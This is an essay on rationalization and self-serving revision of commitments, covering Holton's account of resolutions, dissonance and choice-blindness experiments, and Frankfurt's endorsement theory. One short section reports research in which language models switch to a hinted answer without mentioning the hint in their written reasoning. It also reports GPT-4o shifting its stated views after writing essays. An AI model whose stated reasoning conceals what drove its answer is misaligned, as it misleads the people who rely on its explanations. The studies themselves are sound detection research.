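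Some experimental evidence fits the model. In a 1979 study by Snyder and colleagues, people chose between watching a film alone and watching one with a person in a wheelchair. They tended to join the person when the film was the same and to watch alone when the films differed, and the design ruled out a simple liking for one of the films as the explanation. Some of them seem to have wanted to avoid the person all along but could not justify it until they could tell themselves that they preferred the other film. Cherepanov and colleagues show that this pattern of choices does not strictly prove this, because someone might like to sit with the person and yet be unable to justify it when a different film is showing. That sounds far-fetched, but we reject it because of our assumptions about what people can justify, which we cannot confirm from the choices alone.

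An observer learns even less from choices that don't look odd. They may reflect what a person likes, or only what she can justify, regardless of what she likes. For years Nora gave away a tenth of her income, and nobody could have told from this alone whether she was glad to give or just lacked a good enough reason to stop.

### What happens when the rationales multiply

Unlike Dee's, Nora's rationales can change. When she accepts her colleague's argument about shared life, she gains a rationale that ranks the flat above giving to strangers. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that this is why debates about abstract principles matter so much in social life, since they can change what people do without changing what they like or can do.

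Their article does not consider what would happen if the set of rationales kept growing, but the answer follows from their definitions. If each option has a rationale that ranks it above all the others, Dee does what she prefers.

To prove this, take any menu B and any option x on it. Some rationale ranks x above all other options, including those in B, so Dee can justify choosing x from B. This holds for every option in B, so J(B) is the whole of B. Dee chooses her favourite from J(B), so she chooses her favourite from B.

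By the same definitions, a new rationale never makes an option harder to justify, so J(B) can grow but not shrink as Dee adds rationales. Each addition therefore either leaves her choice unchanged or moves her to an option she likes more. She doesn't need a separate rationale for every option, because a single one is enough if it ranks the options exactly as she likes them, such as the thought that whatever she most wants is best. If she wants only one forbidden option, she needs only a rationale that ranks it first.

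A person who had reached this point could still give a reason for everything she did, and she might believe it. Her choices would be perfectly orderly, without the switching that revealed Dee's constraint. Commitments therefore restrain an agent only if she cannot freely add new ones to suit her wishes.

Most people's wishes have some influence here but not complete control. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, cites the psychologist Dan Ariely's finding that people will take a can of Coca-Cola from a shared refrigerator but not a dollar bill left there on a plate, although the bill is worth less. They can tell themselves that taking a drink is hardly stealing, but they can't so easily say that about money. Feddersen, in the Kellogg summary, leaves open how a group decides which rationales are acceptable. If other people help decide this, a person cannot add to her own set of rationales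 just as she pleases.

An observer might even be able to infer someone's set of justifications from her choices. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) shows that this is possible if we know what she really prefers, in a variant of the model where each justification is itself a preference over outcomes. If we did this twice, we could see that a new justification had appeared in between, but not why, so the model describes both versions of Nora identically.

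### Resolutions as a way to stop the search

Someone who knows that wanting something leads her to find new justifications for it could try not to look for any while the desire is strong. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* argues that resolutions work mainly by preventing this search. It defines a resolution as an intention whose function is partly to defeat contrary inclinations that the person fears she will have. For example, she may decide in advance to work this evening because she expects to want to do something else by then.

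Holton thinks temptation often works by changing a person's judgment. According to Liberman, Holton's explanation is that people foresee that they will probably give in, and they are uncomfortable believing that they are about to do something they ought not to. They can remove the discomfort by deciding that it would be all right after all. In Holton's example, once we start to think about chocolate, we convince ourselves that it will be more enjoyable than we had expected and that the case for abstaining is weaker, at least today. Almost every rule has exceptions, so with a little ingenuity we can find one that fits.

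In his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Holton therefore analyses a resolution as a pair of intentions. The first-order intention is to do something, such as keep giving a tenth. The second-order intention is not to let the first be deflected, which mainly means not reconsidering it. If Nora never reopens the question of what she owes to strangers, she has no occasion to change her judgment about it.

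She can do this without putting the matter out of her mind. Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it. Reconsidering means suspending the resolution while thinking afresh about what to do, which he compares to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. Rehearsing means only reminding oneself of the resolution, and perhaps of the reasons for it, which is like inspecting the bolts without removing them. He admits that one often turns into the other.

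Holton thinks people usually have this much control over their thoughts, because changing one's mind about a resolution takes many steps and they can stop after the first. He compares it to long multiplication. Almost anyone can obey an instruction not to do a long multiplication, whereas nobody can obey an instruction not to think of the number two. Similarly, Nora may be unable to avoid thinking of the larger flat, but she can avoid working out what she would have to believe in order to take it.

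Holton supports this with a study of dieters by Frank Wieber and colleagues. Dieters who formed a specific plan, such as freezing any left-overs immediately, were more successful than those who only had the goal of losing weight. But when they added a reason to the plan, "because I want to remain slim", the advantage disappeared. Holton thinks that seeing the left-overs then also reminded the dieters of their reason, and they began to reconsider it and found grounds for an exception. Other explanations are possible. For example, a longer plan may be slower to trigger. But if Holton is right, a tempted person can begin to lose her commitment by recalling her reasons for it, which is what we would expect a reflective person to do.

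The wording of the resolution matters too. Holton compares rules a government could adopt for treating detainees. A rule to treat them "as well as circumstances permit" is too open, because people who want to torture will say that circumstances require it. A ban on one named technique encourages interrogators to invent another, while a ban on causing any pain or humiliation would forbid even some medical care and ordinary imprisonment. He thinks "We don't torture" is a better rule than any of these. By the same reasoning, Nora would do better to resolve to give a tenth every month than to be as generous as she can afford.

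But no wording can protect a rule once someone reopens the question of what the words mean. In Holton's account, the Bush administration began to reconsider its interrogation methods in 2002, and its lawyers then defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it resembled the pain of organ failure or death. An official who accepted that definition could still say that the country did not torture. Holton blames the reconsideration rather than the rule, which shows how much his account depends on the second intention.

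### Whether temptation can spread to the resolution itself

Liberman doubts that the second intention can do this. Suppose that Nora, on hearing about her pay rise, had resolved to keep giving no matter what flats she might see, and that she then sees the flat. Liberman's argument about this case relies on the principle that if a person seems to have a reason to pursue some end, she will also seem to have an equally strong reason to take the only sensible means to it.

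1. Temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to stop giving and take the flat.
2. She can't do this deliberately without intending to, so she seems to have an equally strong reason to intend it.
3. It makes no sense to intend both to stop giving and to keep giving, so she seems to have a reason to drop her first-order intention.
4. It makes no sense to drop a resolution without any thought, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider that intention.
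5. If she reconsiders it while still intending not to, she acts against her own intention, so she seems to have a reason to drop her second-order intention.
6. She can't sensibly drop that without thinking about it either, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider it as well.

The pressure on the second intention is thus as great as on the first. A third intention, not to reconsider the second, would fail in the same way. Liberman adds that Holton can hardly reject step 5, because his own explanation of why judgment shifts assumes that people are uncomfortable acting against what they think they should do.

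However, two intentions under equal pressure need not be equally likely to give way, because one may have more support. Liberman accepts this, but doubts that people generally have any reason to maintain the second intention that isn't just a reason to maintain the first. A person's knowledge that she reasons badly when tempted is plausibly such a reason. If Nora has noticed that she tends to conclude she owes others less whenever she wants something expensive, she has a reason not to decide whether to give money to strangers while she is tempted, even though this doesn't show that she should give it. Almost anyone who makes a resolution has the same reason, since a person who trusted her judgment under temptation could wait and decide then.

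*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a difficulty for any reply of this kind. Temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that additional reasons for holding out will not be enough. That seems right if Nora has to weigh all these reasons in front of the flat. But Holton holds that not reconsidering must be largely an ingrained habit, because someone who stops to decide whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, young children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Those who waited longest covered their eyes, sang, made up games or, in one case, took a nap, rather than dwelling on the advantages of waiting.

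The best reply to Liberman is therefore that Nora, knowing she is unreliable, has good reason to cultivate a habit of not reopening such questions, and that when temptation comes, the habit works without her having to think about her unreliability. This is a partial concession to Liberman, because the habit now does much of what Holton wanted the second intention to do.

Her own solution is to replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People often act against a desire without being irrational, as when they reluctantly file their taxes, so step 5 no longer applies. But for the same reason, Nora could reconsider her principle without inconsistency while wishing that she wouldn't. Liberman says the desire can hold if it is strong enough, and a person who cares about carrying out her plans may well have such a desire. Still, *Resolution and Resolve* raises the same difficulty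 for her account as for Holton's. A desire about her intentions could presumably shift to suit her wishes, just as the self-serving Nora's principle did.

### When it is reasonable to reopen the question

Holton allows people to reconsider their resolutions in some cases. A person who never reconsidered anything would be safe from rationalization but stuck with all her mistakes. He imagines resolving, out of curiosity, to go without water for two days. After one day the thirst is far worse than expected, and persisting for the sake of so trivial a resolution would be mere stubbornness. He also allows a person to reconsider when the resolution no longer serves its purpose, when something much more important comes up, or when she realizes that keeping it would be seriously wrong.

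Holton thinks a resolution generally gives a person a strong reason not to reconsider it when the prompt is the very desire it was meant to defeat. This may seem irrational, because she would be refusing to think about something that might change her mind. Holton compares her refusal to avoiding long division under a perverse god who punishes every correct answer. It would be irrational for people to train themselves to get the sums wrong, but avoiding them would only be inconvenient.

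The protection ends once Nora reconsiders. Her earlier resolution is then just one consideration among others and may not be decisive. Holton is wary of giving it more weight, because a person can't usually create a reason to do something merely by intending to do it. Bales and Handfield (2021) disagree, arguing that resolutions do provide reasons. Even on their view, a good enough argument could outweigh Nora's resolution.

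It remains unclear how she could notice the exceptional cases without constantly checking for them. Holton suspects that people have an unconscious alarm, separate from deliberation, that starts them thinking when some threshold is crossed, like a car's low-fuel light. It hardly matters if the alarm goes off too easily for a diet, but it does for more serious matters, and a strong desire may be just the kind of thing that sets it off.

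A simple compromise would be for Nora to listen to her colleague with interest, keep giving for now, and return to his argument once the flat had gone to someone else. The honest Nora would then lose a flat she could have taken with a clear conscience. That loss may be acceptable, but waiting is harder to defend if the old principle is harming someone in the meantime.

### What the timing of a change shows

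According to Holton, someone who comes to believe that her resolution rested on a false premise is not weak-willed in giving it up, even if her new belief is unreasonable. But the belief must not be a rationalization set off by the desires that the resolution was supposed to defeat. To apply this to Nora, we would need to know what set off her change of mind, and the most obvious clue is that she changed it within a month of seeing the flat.

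This is some evidence against her, but weaker than it seems. People rarely examine a principle that is easy to live by, so honest changes of mind also tend to come when a principle has just become hard to live by. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten self-serving revisions come at such moments, and half of genuine ones do. An observer who at first thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that Nora's revision was self-serving at about 64 per cent. That would be enough to justify looking more closely at her reasons, but not enough to conclude that the revision was self-serving.

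The timing is more informative if we also know when she first heard the argument. Rioux points out in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence* that some judgments people make under temptation are correct responses to relevant considerations that have only just emerged. If Nora had never heard the argument before her colleague put it to her, hearing it could by itself explain why she changed her mind then. The self-serving Nora already knew the argument, so the flat is the more obvious explanation, though not the only one, because people sometimes come to appreciate an old argument after living a little longer.

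Nora could treat the change as a disagreement between herself now and herself a month ago. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that such a disagreement might undercut a tempted person's judgment and sometimes make it irrational to act on that judgment. Her earlier self had no flat to gain and may have been the better judge. But the honest Nora later thought through the replies to her objections, which her earlier self had not done, so she should not simply defer to whichever self was calmer.

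We could also check whether the new view outlasts the temptation. Rioux describes people who decide that they should give in and then return to their original view once the temptation has subsided. If Nora lost the flat to another tenant and began giving again the next month, with no new argument to explain the change, we would have good reason to think that she had held her new principle because of the flat. This test works for chocolate, which is soon eaten or out of sight, but it works badly for a lease. Nora still lives in the flat and needs the new principle as much as she did on the day she signed, so we can learn little from her steady belief in it.

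She might even protect it with a resolution. Whenever a charity writes to her, she feels a pang and begins to wonder whether she was right to stop. She could treat the pang as a temptation, remind herself that she settled the matter long ago, and throw the letter away without reconsidering.

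## What experiments show about people who change their values to fit their conduct

A person's friends can't tell why she changed her mind, because they can't see what she would have believed if she hadn't been tempted. An experimenter can study many people and randomly choose which of them face a temptation. If those who would gain from a new principle adopt it more often than those who wouldn't, the prospect of gain probably made the difference. The ideal study would measure a commitment that people had held for years, randomly give half of them a strong incentive to abandon it, and measure their beliefs again a day later and a year later.

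Psychologists have not run that study, which would be hard to run ethically. They have studied smaller changes, such as changes in how much people like a toaster or what they think of tuition fees, and occasionally changes in the moral principles people endorse. For each result, we need to know whether a wish caused the change. Someone whose opinions shift with the order of the questions isn't rationalizing unless she wanted to reach the new ones.

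### Coming to like what one has chosen

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) describes an experiment with 225 women students at the University of Minnesota. Each woman rated eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Brehm then let most of them choose one of two articles as payment for taking part. Some chose between articles they had rated about equally, and others between articles they had rated two or three points apart. Brehm boxed the chosen article and put it with the woman's belongings. Later in the session, with all the articles out of sight, she rated all eight again. Brehm then explained the experiment and kept the chosen article.

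He corrected the new ratings for the drift that ordinarily occurs when people rate something twice. Among women who had faced a close choice and learned nothing more about the two articles, the chosen article's rating rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected one's fell by 0.66. After an easier choice, the rise was 0.38 and the fall 0.24. Other women, who had been given an article instead of choosing it, liked it no better than before, so owning something was not enough to make a woman like it more.

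Brehm's adviser, Leon Festinger, had a theory that explained this. He held that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts and actions conflict, and that they try to get rid of it. A woman who takes the toaster gives up whatever she liked about the radio, and she can feel better about that by deciding the radio was nothing special. If Festinger was right, she resembles the self-serving Nora, because her values change to fit what she does.

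Psychologists repeated the design for half a century and kept getting the same result. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, then argued that ratings of the chosen and rejected items could move apart even if nobody's preferences had changed. A person's first ratings capture her preferences only roughly, and her choice reveals more about them. Suppose a woman gives the toaster and the lamp 6 points each, although she really likes one at 6.5 and the other at 5.5. She will tend to choose the one she likes better. If her ratings are right on average, our best guess is that she will rate it 6.5 the next time and the other 5.5. The gap between her ratings would then grow by a point, even though she likes each item exactly as much as before.

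Brehm left out 48 women who chose the article they had rated lower, and he reported that leaving them out could not account for his results. But including them would not solve the problem, because their choices also reveal what they liked from the start.

Chen and Risen tested for this effect by having 80 students in Chicago rank fifteen art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half made this choice before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, when the choice could no longer affect it, yet the prints they went on to choose and reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in one of the traditional ways, they found a statistically significant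 effect of choosing.

The experiment had 40 students in each group, too few to rule out that choosing also had a real effect. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the general theorem behind the objection is incorrect as stated, though they could recover part of it. The art print results still show that the traditional design can produce a change in rankings that choosing did not cause.

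Researchers can avoid the problem by having people make a choice that cannot reflect their preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked 21 people how happy they would be to take a holiday in each of 80 places. They then told participants that pairs of place names would flash on a screen too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to pick the one they preferred by pressing a button. In fact, the screen showed only nonsense strings. After each press, two places appeared, with a star above the one the participant had supposedly chosen.

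People then rated the holiday destinations they believed they had chosen slightly higher than before, by roughly a tenth of a point or less on a six-point scale, while their ratings of the rejected destinations did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the selection, and ratings did not change reliably. So it seems to matter that people think they made the choice themselves. But the groups were small, and the holidays were hypothetical.

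Other researchers have since used several designs that deal with Chen and Risen's objection. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which is moderate for psychology, and no evidence that journals had published only the successful studies. Choosing something therefore probably changes how much people say they like it.

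It is less clear that they change their ratings to feel better. Sharot and colleagues point out that their result also fits the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people work out what they like partly by watching what they do. Someone who wrongly thinks she picked Greece may conclude that she must like it, without trying to make herself feel better.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used real money to test whether people infer their preferences from their own past choices. They asked a large online sample in Britain to choose between a target lottery and an alternative. The alternative was randomly assigned to be plainly better or plainly worse, so chance determined whether a sensible person would reject or accept the target. Each person later chose between the target and a new lottery that was not clearly better or worse. People took the target almost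 equally often whether they had accepted or rejected it before.

This is evidence against the idea that people learn to prefer whatever they have picked, at least when the options are sums of money with known odds. It is weaker evidence against Festinger's dissonance theory, because someone who has turned down a plainly worse lottery has nothing to feel uneasy about.

Even if dissonance does explain the toaster and holiday results, the changes were in first-order preferences, such as how much a woman likes her toaster, not in higher-order commitments.

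### Arguing against one's own opinion

Opinions about public policy are closer to commitments, and psychologists have often tried to change them by a method called induced compliance. An experimenter gets students to write in favour of a policy they oppose, telling some that they are free to refuse and simply instructing the others to write. According to dissonance theory, students who feel free to refuse have no excuse for what they wrote, so they should ease their discomfort by moving towards the view they defended. Many experiments seemed to confirm this.

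Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and included 3,822 of them in the main analysis. They based their study on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group and reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

In most of the laboratories, students learned that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group had the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that whether to do it was completely up to them, and they signed a form saying they understood this. A third group wrote about other issues the university might look into. Everyone then rated the rise on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more support.

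The reminder made students feel freer to decline, but it did not affect their opinions. Those who had heard it rated the fee rise 2.60 on average, and those who had simply received instructions rated it 2.66, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations that was, if anything, in the wrong direction. Students who had written about other matters rated it 2.14. So arguing for higher fees made students a little more favourable to them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not they felt free to refuse, though they remained strongly opposed.

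Writing against their own view also made students more uncomfortable, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who felt free to refuse, the students who reported the most discomfort tended to support the rise least. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their opinions to relieve discomfort, unless the students who changed theirs had already stopped feeling uncomfortable. The students reported how they had felt only after giving their opinions, so the data cannot show whether this happened.

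Critics replied that students who had simply received instructions still felt fairly free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that participants in that condition had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which were still presented as support for the theory. Another team reanalysed the data and found that among students who argued for the rise, those who felt freer had changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues think this may have another explanation, for example that students with very firm views might both feel less free while writing and be harder to persuade.

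The researchers tested only one design, so they do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory. But they list about a hundred earlier experiments with that design, most of which had fewer than 25 people in each group and none of which was preregistered. Samples that small give very imprecise estimates, and if journals prefer striking results, the published estimates will tend to be too large. We should therefore be much less confident than the textbooks were that freely acting against an opinion makes people abandon it.

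The smaller effect that did appear may have arisen because people find their own arguments persuasive. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may notice some good ones, even without wanting to believe the conclusion.

### Defending an answer one did not give

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people explained choices they had never made. The experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

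Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap at once in only 13 per cent of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting those who said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Many explained why they preferred the face in their hand, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people even mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

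People who explain a choice they never made cannot be reporting what led them to it, so a sincere and fluent explanation is poor evidence of why a person made a choice. But the participants had no reason to want the face they had not chosen. They were trying to make sense of a photograph a stranger had given them, and most of us would trust the stranger rather than suspect a trick. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so some trace of their real preference had survived.

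In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the method to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale of 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. Others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a lightly glued slip had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing two statements with the opposite meaning. The participants' original ratings were still on the page, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

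The experimenters asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. People corrected about half of the reversed answers, usually saying they must have misread the question. But 69 per cent accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes before. They accepted about as many reversed answers on general principles as on current issues. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

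The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more often they noticed the change, which suggests that they had some real convictions. Even at the ends of the scale, though, they missed nearly a third of the changes. Politically active people noticed changes more often on current issues than on abstract principles. Some of the people who missed changes may have half remembered their answers and trusted the form.

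A change in preference that lasts only as long as the conversation is weak evidence of a changed commitment. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, noted that earlier studies had found a greater liking for swapped options, but only within seconds of the choice. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reversed some of people's answers about political issues and asked for their opinions again a week later. Opinions had moved towards the false answers, especially among people who had given arguments for them.

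This is the best evidence that a reason someone makes up on the spot can help create a real attitude. It supports the earlier suggestion that John Dashwood could begin by pretending and end up believing. But the experimenters chose the new answer without regard to what participants wanted. The participants may have formed a false belief about what they thought and then reasoned honestly from it, whereas the self-serving Nora knows that she used to give away a tenth of her income.

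People can also keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change. Schwitzgebel and Ellis discuss Jonathan Haidt's interviews about a fictional brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and are closer afterwards. Most people say it was wrong. They may mention birth defects, and when the interviewer reminds them of the contraception, they turn to harm to the relationship. Eventually some say they can't explain it but just know. Haidt thinks disgust produces the judgment and people then look for reasons to support it. His critics dispute this, and one might reasonably doubt that things would turn out so well in real life. If Haidt is right, though, the interviews are much more direct evidence of a biased search for reasons than the photographs are.

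### Fitting the principle to the verdict

Uhlmann and colleagues (2009) came close to testing for self-serving revision in *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*. They asked people whether it was permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a larger number, and gave the man a name typical of either white or black Americans. When the name suggested that he was white, political liberals were more willing to endorse the general principle that good consequences can justify such a sacrifice. More conservative participants showed no such difference.

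When liberals saw both versions one after the other, they showed the bias only in the first and then judged the second the same way. They seem to have thought that the principle applied to everyone, so they could hardly have accepted the man's race as a reason for choosing it. This counts against the argument, which a liberal might make, that the history of racism makes the two cases different.

Conservatives showed a similar pattern when asked about military action that would unintentionally kill civilians. They were more willing to accept the deaths of Iraqi civilians than of American ones, while liberals made no significant distinction. Uhlmann and colleagues could randomly assign which version people saw but not their politics, so they also tried to influence the motive itself by exposing people to words or ideas associated with either patriotism or multiculturalism. Those exposed to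 patriotism were more willing to excuse American forces for killing Iraqi civilians, but not Iraqis for killing American civilians. This comes closest to testing the motive's effect directly, though many other findings that relied on such subtle cues have failed to replicate.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 study of college admissions by Gordon Hodson and colleagues. Participants assessed applicants who had either good test scores and a mediocre school record or the reverse. Those who had scored high on a measure of subtle racial prejudice tended to rate black applicants lower than white ones. When asked afterward how much each criterion should count, they tended to give more weight to whichever one the black applicant was weaker on. Less prejudiced participants did not do this.

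These participants ranked whichever standard suited their verdict highest, which is one way Nora could justify the flat. The less prejudiced participants saw the same files and did not do this, so the order of the questions or a general wish to be consistent cannot be the whole explanation. But Hodson did not measure what people had thought of the criteria beforehand. Many probably had no settled view about how to weigh a school record against a test, so they may have formed a convenient standard without giving up one they already held.

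Professional philosophers have, or at least ought to have, settled views about moral principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave them pairs of moral cases in different orders, then asked about the general principles the cases illustrate. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end can be worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it substantially affected which principles the philosophers then endorsed.

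A philosopher who has just judged two cases alike may be reluctant to endorse a principle that distinguishes them. She would then be fitting her principle to her verdict, and her training would help her defend the result. But she had nothing to gain from either verdict, and philosophers often revise a principle in good faith because it conflicts with their judgment about a case. In this study, however, the judgment depended on something irrelevant. The study shows that even experts' principles can be unstable, but it gives no reason to think that the philosophers' desires influenced them.

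### Hidden influences on language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without an influence, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a hint such as an expert's supposed answer. They looked for cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity before it wrote anything could rank such a case above one of another kind 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Calling this reasoning "motivated" means only that the hint changed the answer.

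In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) tried the essay design on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's ratings of Vladimir Putin shifted after it wrote an essay for or against him, and they shifted more when the prompt offered a choice of essay. Vaidis and colleagues had not found that effect of choice in people.

### What nobody has measured

The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that rationalization is useful because it lets people learn from their own behaviour. Some who replied thought the evidence for rationalization was exaggerated, and they have a point. The best-known dissonance experiments either had a statistical flaw or failed when repeated on a larger scale, and the effects that survive are modest. Choice blindness is striking, but it concerns answers that people had no wish to change. Among the studies of principles, only Uhlmann's and Hodson's give good reason to suspect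 a motive, and neither followed anyone who already held a principle and then abandoned it.

However, this doesn't show that rationalization is rare. A student who spends half an hour in a laboratory has little to lose by keeping her opinions, whereas Nora would lose the flat. People may rationalize much more when they want something badly. They may also hold more firmly to a principle they have kept for years at some sacrifice, and we can learn little from the experiments about which tendency is stronger.

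Some researchers have begun to look outside the laboratory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, draws on studies of military conscription and of hazing in student fraternities. These experiences are far harder on people than writing an essay, and researchers can follow them for longer. But conscripts and new fraternity members have to make sense of something unpleasant they have been through, whereas Nora's principle keeps her from something she would enjoy.

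No study has yet measured a lasting, self-serving change in a deeply held commitment. Researchers could look for one by presenting people who have long given away part of their income with a new argument about what they owe to strangers. Everyone would get the same argument, but the researchers would randomly tell some people that accepting it would save them a large sum and others that it would cost them a large sum. They would then need to measure each person's commitment again once the money no longer mattered.

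Suppose 30 in every 100 of those who stood to gain gave up their old principle for good, compared with 20 in every 100 of those who stood to lose. If the prospect of money never made anyone keep the old principle, it would explain about ten of the 30 changes, and the other 20 people would have changed their minds anyway. All 30 might give the same argument, and we could not tell from the study which ten had accepted it for the money.

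## Why agreement between desire and commitment does not make a choice one's own

The honest Nora and the self-serving Nora hold the same opinions when they move into the same flat, and each approves of the desire that led her to move. If endorsing the desire behind a choice is enough to make it one's own, then both of them chose for themselves. The argument against this view has five steps.

1. A person passes the test of endorsement if the desire she acts on fits her higher-order commitments.
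2. When a desire and a commitment conflict, she can make them fit by changing either one.
3. If she gives up the desire because of the commitment, her commitment has governed her impulse. If she gives up the commitment because of the desire, her impulse has governed her commitment.
4. Both changes can end in exactly the same fit, so a test that looks only at the fit cannot reveal which of them took place.
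5. Therefore, passing the test does not show that her commitment governed her impulse.

*It's Easy Being Free* makes much the same argument against Frankfurt. It describes a person whose will conflicts with her second-order volitions but who could change her will with enough therapy. A follower of Frankfurt would recommend the therapy, but the person could instead revise her second-order volitions to suit the will she already has. That might be more rational, since second-order volitions arguably respond better to reasons than the will does. If either method gives her free will, free will seems too easy to get. The paper adds that people readily change their view of themselves to reduce cognitive dissonance. The evidence for that is now weaker than it once seemed, but the argument depends only on such changes being possible.

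Endorsement could still be necessary for autonomy, since someone who acts on a desire she disapproves of, like the unwilling addict, does seem to lack control of herself. The argument shows only that approving of the desire would not prove that she had control.

A defender of Frankfurt could accept all five steps and still hold that a person governs herself whenever she endorses what moves her, however she came to endorse it. But this gives up the reason endorsement seemed important. The unwilling addict can call his craving alien because he has a view of it that the craving did not give him. Suppose that after a year the drug also made people glad to be addicted. He would become a willing addict with the will he wanted, but we would more naturally say that the craving had worn down his resistance than that he had taken charge of his life.

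Nobody chooses all her commitments from nothing, as the defender might point out. Nora may have got her old principle from her parents, or from a book she read at twenty. But the complaint against the self-serving Nora is only that her desire for the flat led her to adopt the same principle she is supposed to use to decide whether to act on that desire. Her parents' influence would not have compromised her old principle in this way, because they were not trying to justify her getting the flat.

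Zimmerman (2000), who supports Frankfurt's theory, worries about a similar problem in *Making Do*. He considers the late Stoic idea that a person can free himself by adapting to necessity, so that he wants only what is feasible. On this view, a prisoner who came to want to stay in his cell would stay there freely, even though he could not leave. Zimmerman finds this repellent, but he thinks there is a very plausible argument that Frankfurt is committed to it. Frankfurt holds that people can act freely without being able to do otherwise, as long as they have the right attitude to what moves them.

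The prisoner changes his desires to fit his situation, whereas Nora changes her principle to fit her desire. She could have stayed in her old flat and kept giving. But both remove a conflict by giving up whatever is easiest to give up. When a preference changes in this way without the person's control, philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* argues that such preferences undermine autonomy because the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them.

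Zimmerman's remedy is a condition that is only weakly historical. It concerns mainly how a manipulated person now responds to the manipulation and why he strives to be wholehearted. Zimmerman finds it ironic that Michael Slote urged Frankfurt to accept the Stoic side of his own theory, since Slote also recommended a stronger condition on how people acquire their desires, which would have let Frankfurt avoid the Stoic conclusion.

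### Frankfurt's answers to the regress

Critics had already raised a more basic difficulty. If Nora's desire for the flat needs the approval of a second-order desire, it is unclear why that second-order desire needs no approval from a third. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) separates two problems here. One is the regress, since each desire seems to need approval from another above it. The other is authority, because even if the series stops, the last desire in it is still only a desire, and we need to know why it should count as the person's own view.

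If we asked the self-serving Nora whether she approved of her desire for the flat, she would say yes. She would also say yes if we asked whether she approved of that approval, and so on, so the regress alone would not trouble her. The problem of authority is more serious for her, because her desire for the flat may be producing all these answers.

Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's attempts to solve these problems over two decades. His first, in 1971, was decisive identification, in which a person decides that no further question about her second-order volition remains. Watson objected in 1975 that this was arbitrary, because the person was just refusing to let the series of higher-order desires continue.

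Piper (1985) develops this objection in *Two Conceptions of the Self*. People stop examining themselves for many reasons, including tiredness and lack of interest. Refusing to consider my own doubts does not resolve them, just as refusing to consider your side of a dispute does not settle which of us is right. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, she adds that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains. A careful observer will keep finding questions in an unresolved matter.

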